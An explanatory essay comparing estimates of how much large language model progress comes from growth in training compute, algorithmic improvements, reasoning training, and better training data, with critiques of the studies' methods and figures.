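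Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share of the gains fell because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018. They found no sign that progress in algorithms had slowed. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined gain. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no models in their data show even a 10,000-fold reduction in the compute needed.

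The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Ho's team estimate that its introduction in 2017 was worth a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. They add that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, because their formula would count some of that benefit as a gain from compute.

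### The leading models from 2022 to 2025

The highest estimate of compute's share comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper examines whether the leading companies owe their position to secret techniques or to compute. It uses the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

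Their regression equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, corrected for lucky guesses. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and about 1 at 73%. They stretch out the two ends of the scale, where scores change slowly. C is training compute, and β₀ is a constant. The term δ depends on which of three periods a model comes from, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. ν depends on the developer, and ε is what the other terms don't explain about an individual model's score.

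Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so Mertens and colleagues can convert any other effect into an equivalent increase in compute. Shared progress from the first period to the last raises them by 0.69, as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

Differences between developers can be much larger. Microsoft and Nvidia get about as much from their compute as small developers would get from 60 times as much. The largest factor is 61, while DeepSeek's is only 2.3. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show any difference from small developers. These factors include the effects of better training data and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as better algorithms.

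Models from the same developer also vary in how efficiently they use compute. After removing the effects of period and developer, Mertens's team found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

For the highest-scoring models, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. More precisely, compute accounts for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. A separate calculation explains the rise from the first score, 30.2%, to the second, 84.6%:

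| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Differences between developers | +0.3 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The entry is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. Repeating the analysis on difficult mathematics problems gave compute a somewhat smaller share, about 75%.

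Better methods did more for small models. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and Mertens's team attribute the saving about equally to shared progress and to differences between developers. The last model in the comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left. The 50-fold figure probably overstates the saving because it omits the compute that went into the larger model.

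Mertens's team conclude that a company or country without access to growing amounts of compute is likely to fall behind at the frontier. They also expect frontier progress to slow significantly if growth in compute slows.

### How much the leading models' compute really grew

The large share of the gains credited to compute depends on the finding that the top models' compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 (July 2023) to 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). At the usual pace of fivefold a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold in those 19 months.

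The 5,000-fold growth is partly due to the starting point, Llama 2 70B, which was the best model in the dataset for that period but well behind the actual frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 would reduce the growth to about 190-fold.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute, so Mertens's team used estimates from LifeArchitect, a website run by Alan Thompson. The resulting figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is four times the highest current estimate for any model, which is for GPT-6 Astra, released 19 months after GPT-4.5.

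Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 are much lower, though they differ from each other. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5 used slightly less training compute than Grok 4, which would put it somewhat below 5 × 10²⁶. The table below applies the 0.79 from the regression to each of these figures.

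| Comparison | Growth in compute | Effect of compute on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as in the study | 5,000-fold | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with the study's figure for GPT-4.5 | 190-fold | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 24-fold | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3-fold | 0.4 |

Shared progress contributes 0.7 over the same period, so compute contributes more in three of the four comparisons. Only in the first, though, does compute dominate nearly as much as Mertens's team reports.

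Guesses about undisclosed compute can also make the argument circular. If researchers assume that a high score means a lot of compute, they will then find that compute explains high scores. Thompson's estimate of the size of xAI's Grok-3 drew partly on its benchmark performance, though Elon Musk later gave the same figure of 3 trillion parameters. Epoch AI likewise infers the compute of some models from their scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another Epoch AI analysis uses a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

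Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, which left 793 models, the best of which was DeepSeek V3. Compute still made the largest contribution, at 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

This check uses a compute figure for DeepSeek V3 that is about 18 times too high. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. The 6ND rule should count only the parameters in use, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens. The study uses 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the rule gives for all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 is also absent from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

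With the lower figure, compute grew only about fourfold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3. Compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.5, below that of shared progress. A full correction would require refitting the regression, since other mixture-of-experts models may have the same error. The published breakdown for DeepSeek V3 is also unreliable because its four parts add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5.

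### Differences between models and progress over time

Much of the study's evidence concerns why some models score higher than others, which is a separate question from why models improve over time. Suppose developers released the same mix of small and large models every year while methods steadily improved. Compute would explain most of the differences in score, because large models would beat small ones every year, but all of the progress over time would come from better methods.

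Among the 809 models, one at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, a difference worth about 2.5 in log-odds. Shared progress over the whole period was worth only 0.7. In the Shapley decomposition, compute accounts for 32% of the differences in score and shared progress for at most 10%, partly because the sample contains so many small models. Compute, period and developer together leave 47% of the differences unexplained.

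The results also changed when Mertens's team ran the regression on just the 61 largest models from major developers. Ten times more compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress added 0.80. By the study's conversion, shared progress among these models was worth a 51-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. With so few models the 51-fold figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that the full sample understates how much large models gained from better methods.

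The rate of shared progress in the full sample is less unusual than the shares of credit. A 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months is roughly 3.5-fold a year, compared with a little under threefold in Ho and colleagues' study. The shares differ mostly because the two studies have different figures for how fast compute grew. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold a year, compute accounts for 56% to 61% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. If software improves sixfold a year, as the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated, compute's share is 47%.

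### What happened after the data end

GPT-4.5, the last model in the study, was also the last that OpenAI planned to build by its original method of pre-training ever larger models on ever more data, according to Fortune (2025). Many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

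Mertens's team left out ten reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, because it had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When the team added them back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the best models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. Most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold growth each year would have meant a more than 50-fold increase. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

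Epoch AI expected this pause to be temporary. Developers had found that they could gain more by expanding post-training, which until late 2024 typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon take up a large part of the compute budget, and further gains would again require larger training runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The current estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is well above both of Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5.

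## The case that better methods matter as much or more

Better methods and data let developers reach a given level of capability with several times less compute each year. If that saving grows faster than the amount of compute developers use, better methods and data contribute more to progress than added compute does.

With training compute growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, compute's share of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is

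ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln s)

where s is the yearly gain from software. If s is 3, compute's share is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. If s is 10, it is 1.61 / (1.61 + 2.30), or 41%. The shares are equal when software also improves fivefold a year, so the ranking depends on which side of 5 the true figure lies.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Anson Ho of Epoch AI infers from OpenAI models' scores on that test that software improved two- to fivefold a year. For more systematic estimates, researchers either track which model took the least compute to train at each level of capability or fit a statistical model to many results.

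### Tracking the cheapest models

In the first method, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

In an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping ranges of capability. Their estimates run from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider the method quite unreliable.

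Each line passes through only a few models, so the timing of a single release can distort it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year, which is far faster than methods improved. The gap was so large because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for its level of capability.

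The best-known estimate of this kind is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median of his trend lines shows the compute needed to reach a given capability falling 16-fold a year, and an average of the slopes, weighted by his own judgment, gives about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expected about a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

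The average is much higher than the median partly because one line falls 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute.

One critic objected that Scher's result depends on a few inefficient models, mainly Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods, so later developers could easily match them with less compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without these models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that these models were not the main cause of the result.

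Many leading models also have no public compute estimate, so an inefficient model can appear to be the first to reach a level when a more efficient one reached it earlier. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and many use far more compute to answer each question. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied a 13-fold fall over the next year. The two disagreed less about the measured rate than about how much of it reflects better methods.

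Scher measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Developers can catch up by distillation, which is training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation does little to help the developer of the strongest model go further, so using a catch-up rate in the formula above probably overstates software's contribution at the frontier.

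### Fitting a statistical model

The sixfold estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper comes from a statistical model:

C = k ln F + b

Ho and colleagues used Meta's three LLaMA families to estimate k, the benefit of extra training compute. They then calculated b, the quality of the software, for every model and measured how fast it rose among the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, a year of better software raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

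The same figures give a more direct estimate of software's share. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and software alone would have raised it by about 0.30, or 54% of the gain. But the estimate for software ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be from 18% to 91%.

Small changes in k greatly change the estimated yearly gain because k is in the exponent. When Ho's team estimated k from all models with known compute, instead of from Meta's model families, it rose to 0.22 and the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold (95% interval: 1.1 to 6.5). This probably understates software progress, because larger models tend to be newer and the fit counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together gave a yearly gain of 20-fold (95% interval: 7 to 40). Reasonable choices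 of method within one paper can therefore make software's estimated contribution much smaller or much larger than that of compute.

A further problem affects the 2024 study by Ho's team, which found a gain of about threefold a year. Its formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ and that they choose how much to spend on compute and data partly based on how good their methods are.

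This can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if better methods lead developers to use less data. Whitfill tested this on simulated results in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality of methods and amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

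Whitfill also found a sign that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but only about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress equals the effect of time divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, progress looks nine times too fast. Correcting β in the 2024 formula would cut the yearly gain from learning more per token from 2.5-fold to about 11%.

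Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the gap may have a less damaging cause. Ho's team usually left out the irreducible loss, E. Leaving it out makes the effects of data and time look smaller by the same factor, so their ratio would hardly change. Ho has still called the broader objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Experiments in which researchers assign methods and compute at random would be a good way to settle the question.

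### What the estimates imply

In February 2026, Ho reviewed these and other estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that software improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He also listed a threefold estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The table shows what each figure implies if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Interval | Compute's share |
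|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 59% (28–80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× | 59% (30–70%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 47% (29–100%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | 41% (29–70%) |
| Scher's overall view, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× | 35% (23–70%) |

Every interval includes values on both sides of 5, so none of these estimates shows whether compute or software contributes more. The estimates also aren't independent, since they use many of the same models and compute figures.

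Some people think all the central estimates are too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data.

The essay also points out that the same gain can be counted twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and slow connections cut utilization to 40%. If its engineers fix the problem and get back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but the benefit is already counted in the growth of compute. According to the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably included gains of this kind when he guessed in 2025 that methods improve about fourfold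 a year.

As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, which includes the benefit of better data, works out to 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than any of the central estimates in the table, though GPT-2 is very weak by current standards and the pace may differ for more capable models.

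### Reasoning models

The best recent evidence that better methods matter comes from the period after GPT-4, when most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Threefold growth over two and a half years is 1.55-fold a year. If software improved at least threefold a year, compute accounted for at most 29% of those models' gains.

Much of the progress came from reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers usually build these models by training an ordinary language model on examples of worked reasoning, then using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

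*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The model writes 16 answers to each math problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. A problem that the model always or never solves has no effect, because all its answers get the same score.

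Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning models by comparing them with their likely predecessors. Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve linking training compute to scores in OpenAI's earlier models. From it, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across three science and math benchmarks, they estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

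Part of this gain comes from using more compute to answer. Ho and Berg separated this effect from that of reasoning training by using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. About half of the gain came from the training and half from the longer answers, which implies a factor of roughly three for each. With extended reasoning, the model's answers contained 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Users pay for those tokens with every answer, and estimates based on training compute don't include them.

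The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has nevertheless risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. The initial jump from reasoning could also be large. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain of more than a year's progress at the older pace. For R1-Zero, a related model, reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri's team.

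Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by comparing how well several curves predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

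The three measures that sped up mostly cover math and programming, where programs can easily check answers. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute to generate answers at about the same time, so the analysis can't separate their effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Reasoning models may have added to a speed-up that was already under way, or the method may have put the date a few months too early.

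### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, in February 2025. GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute but scored 150.0 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The 12-point difference equals about two years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical calculation. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's pre-training and $2 million on post-training. If the new post-training methods cut the pre-training needed by a factor of ten, OpenAI could have reached the same performance for $20 million plus $2 million, about a ninth of the original cost. By spending somewhat more than $22 million, it could have trained a better model than GPT-4.5 with less compute.

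OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, experimental compute and specialized training data while Anthropic was ahead in coding. On this view, OpenAI chose a smaller model because it could improve that model faster.

The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. Larger models may also have helped train smaller ones. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, partly on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, some of GPT-4.5's compute contributed to o3 without being counted in o3's total.

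### Reinforcement learning takes compute too

People who think compute matters more can reply that reasoning models improved because developers used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that this compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Such growth is easy to miss in total compute. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Making reinforcement learning ten times larger raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. Researchers who look at the total would credit nearly all of the improvement to software. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100.

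Several recent studies have measured what the extra compute buys. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on math problems, and found that results follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of new problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is its starting level. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit, M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

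More compute brings a model closer to its performance ceiling, but better methods can raise that ceiling. In one test by Khatri's team, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curve, the old settings could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. The team also found that some methods that do well in small runs fall behind in large ones.

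Two more studies found regular patterns. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. On such a line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In math, the study's forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, much as in pre-training.

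The pattern also appears in commercial models. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6. Reinforcement learning for the smaller model cost $0.9 million, and its score rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

Reinforcement learning also works better on a model with more pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it did after reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on math text showed the same pattern.

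Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. It helped little when larger models had 16 tries, and more pre-training was often a better use of the compute. If the same holds for frontier models, developers will need more compute for both stages to keep improving them.

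According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, progress might slow once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the training budget that it can grow only as fast as total compute. The index has shown no slowdown so far. GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier, in line with the trend of 14 points a year. But by then developers had returned to larger training runs, including GPT-6 Astra's, so better methods alone might not have kept up that pace.

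## The case that better training data is behind much of the progress

Most estimates of software progress cannot separate better algorithms from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the two by training small language models using methods and text from different years. Six years of improvements in text cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while six years of improvements in methods cut it 3.7-fold.

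Better data lets a model learn more from the same number of tokens, while more data increases the number of tokens, which training compute already includes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens of web text, but 40 billion of them are menus, spam and copied pages that teach it almost nothing. If the developer replaces those with useful text, the model gets 100 billion useful tokens for the same compute. Getting that many from text like the original would take about 167 billion tokens, so for a model of the same size, the replacement has the same effect as increasing training compute 1.67-fold.

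### How developers make a web corpus

Most training text comes from web pages, and many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of them. Each page arrives as HTML, the code browsers use to display it. Extraction programs pull out the readable text and discard navigation bars, hidden elements and styling.

The choice of program for extracting text from web pages matters more than developers long assumed. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common programs on the same pages and filtered the results the same way. Of the pages that passed the filter with at least one program, 61% passed with only one. Keeping pages that passed with any of the programs yielded up to 71% more tokens than using a single program, or 58% more after another round of removing near-copies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus did about as well on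 a broad set of tests as one trained on a single program's output, though its MMLU score was lower (50.8% compared with 52.9%).

Extraction programs can also remove a whole kind of content. One of them, jusText, generally deletes tables. Li's team trained models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. The models scored 11.9% on questions about tables when another program, resiliparse, had extracted those pages, and 1.6% when jusText had. The effect on general ability is smaller. *Dripper* (2025) describes a controlled test in which replacing a standard extraction program with a small language model raised the average score of the model trained on the extracted text by about 1%.

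Deduplication removes copies, which are common because crawlers visit the same page many times and websites copy from one another. A program finds exact copies by computing a short code from each page's text and looking for matching codes. It finds near-copies by comparing small overlapping pieces of the pages. Training on a copy takes as much compute as training on new text but usually teaches the model less.

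Developers then filter what is left. Simple rules remove pages that are in the wrong language or too repetitive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample several filters kept. An English-language filter kept 28% of the tokens. The full set of rules behind RefinedWeb, a public corpus, kept 13%, and the stricter process behind another, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. The DCLM-Baseline process yields about 3.8 trillion tokens from an archive of 240 trillion.

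The strictest filtering step usually uses a trained classifier. Developers give this small program examples of text they consider good and of ordinary web pages. It learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups and scores every page, and the developers keep only the highest-scoring pages. For DCLM-Baseline, the good examples were answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes choosing the good examples from text that has been shown to improve a model.

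Developers mix web pages with other sources, such as code, academic papers and encyclopedias. They can choose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and fitting a formula that predicts test scores from the proportions. More code tends to help with programming tests and may do little for history tests, so how much compute a good mixture saves depends on the test.

Curation, filtering and synthetic text can together save a lot of compute. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites reported gains of 6- to 9-fold from these steps and argues that open projects should therefore devote at least 80% of their development compute to data.

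### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the model's architecture, the starting values of its parameters, the optimizer that adjusts them and the learning-rate schedule. The earliest recipe is GPT-2's, and the latest is that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select pages.

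They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each. This let them change either the corpus or the recipe while keeping the other fixed. That isn't possible in studies of released models, because developers usually change both at once.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing them by loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text. The table gives their estimates and the yearly rates these imply.

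| Source of the gain | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better corpora | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better recipes | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both, if the two gains multiply | 44-fold | 1.88-fold |
| Both, estimated jointly | 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Patel and Han calculate that the gain from data was 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

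The gain seems to come from the quality of the text. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText already has more than that, so a larger corpus would have added little through size alone.

Better text also helped about as much with old recipes as with new ones. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds an effect for the recipe and an effect for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores. Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination in this comparison, so the other 12% could be chance, a real interaction between recipe and corpus, or both.

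The joint estimate is hard to reconcile with the separate ones. A gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to 15-fold over six years, about a third of the 44-fold gain that the separate estimates imply. Noise probably explains some of the gap, and some of the gains from better data and better recipes may overlap. The total gain is therefore much less certain than the finding that data contributed more than recipes.

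Both totals are also low compared with estimates of software progress based on released models, which mostly range from threefold to 20-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves 1.57-fold, compute accounts for 78% of the growth in effective compute and better data for only about 14%. So data could be the larger part of software progress and still contribute much less than compute. But the experiment covers only the pre-training of small models with public methods, so its rate may not apply to leading models.

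The public recipes leave out some important methods. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used, including mixture-of-experts designs with hundreds of small experts and a new optimizer, Muon, which alone gives about a twofold gain. OLMo 2 uses neither, so a newer recipe might narrow the gap between 3.7 and 12.0.

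A rougher calculation for the same period supports the same conclusion. Matching GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 8 to better data and a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, though these figures are guesses.

The experiment's data end in 2025, and the pace has changed since then. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The losses alone don't show whether data, compute or new methods caused the change.

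### Data made for particular tasks

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had suggested a similar experiment a year earlier. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that forecasters count any progress that compute does not explain as algorithmic, when much of it comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference mostly to training text with much more mathematics, code and question-answering.

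Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the 20th century. He thinks developers have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on text that closely targets the skills they measure. Llama 2 may still know more than newer models about obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people need a model with that knowledge.

He says he offers no detailed evidence, and his example doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2 and extra tokens count as compute. Studies based on loss don't settle the question either. In the online discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a coauthor of one such study warned against assuming that data explains whatever gains the study could not trace to algorithms. The study measured loss, and better data may improve performance on tasks more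 than it improves loss.

Developers also pay for data that no web crawl contains. Doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and worked answers. Contractors build environments where models practice tasks during reinforcement learning. Some of these are near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, most of it from large AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, according to Epoch AI.

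AI developers still spend far less on data than on compute, but spending is a poor measure of how much data contributes to progress. A better filter can improve a corpus of trillions of tokens, and developing one takes only researchers' time and some experiments.

Reinforcement learning environments may have mattered most after 2024. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. New tasks explain only part of those gains, because OpenAI also used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

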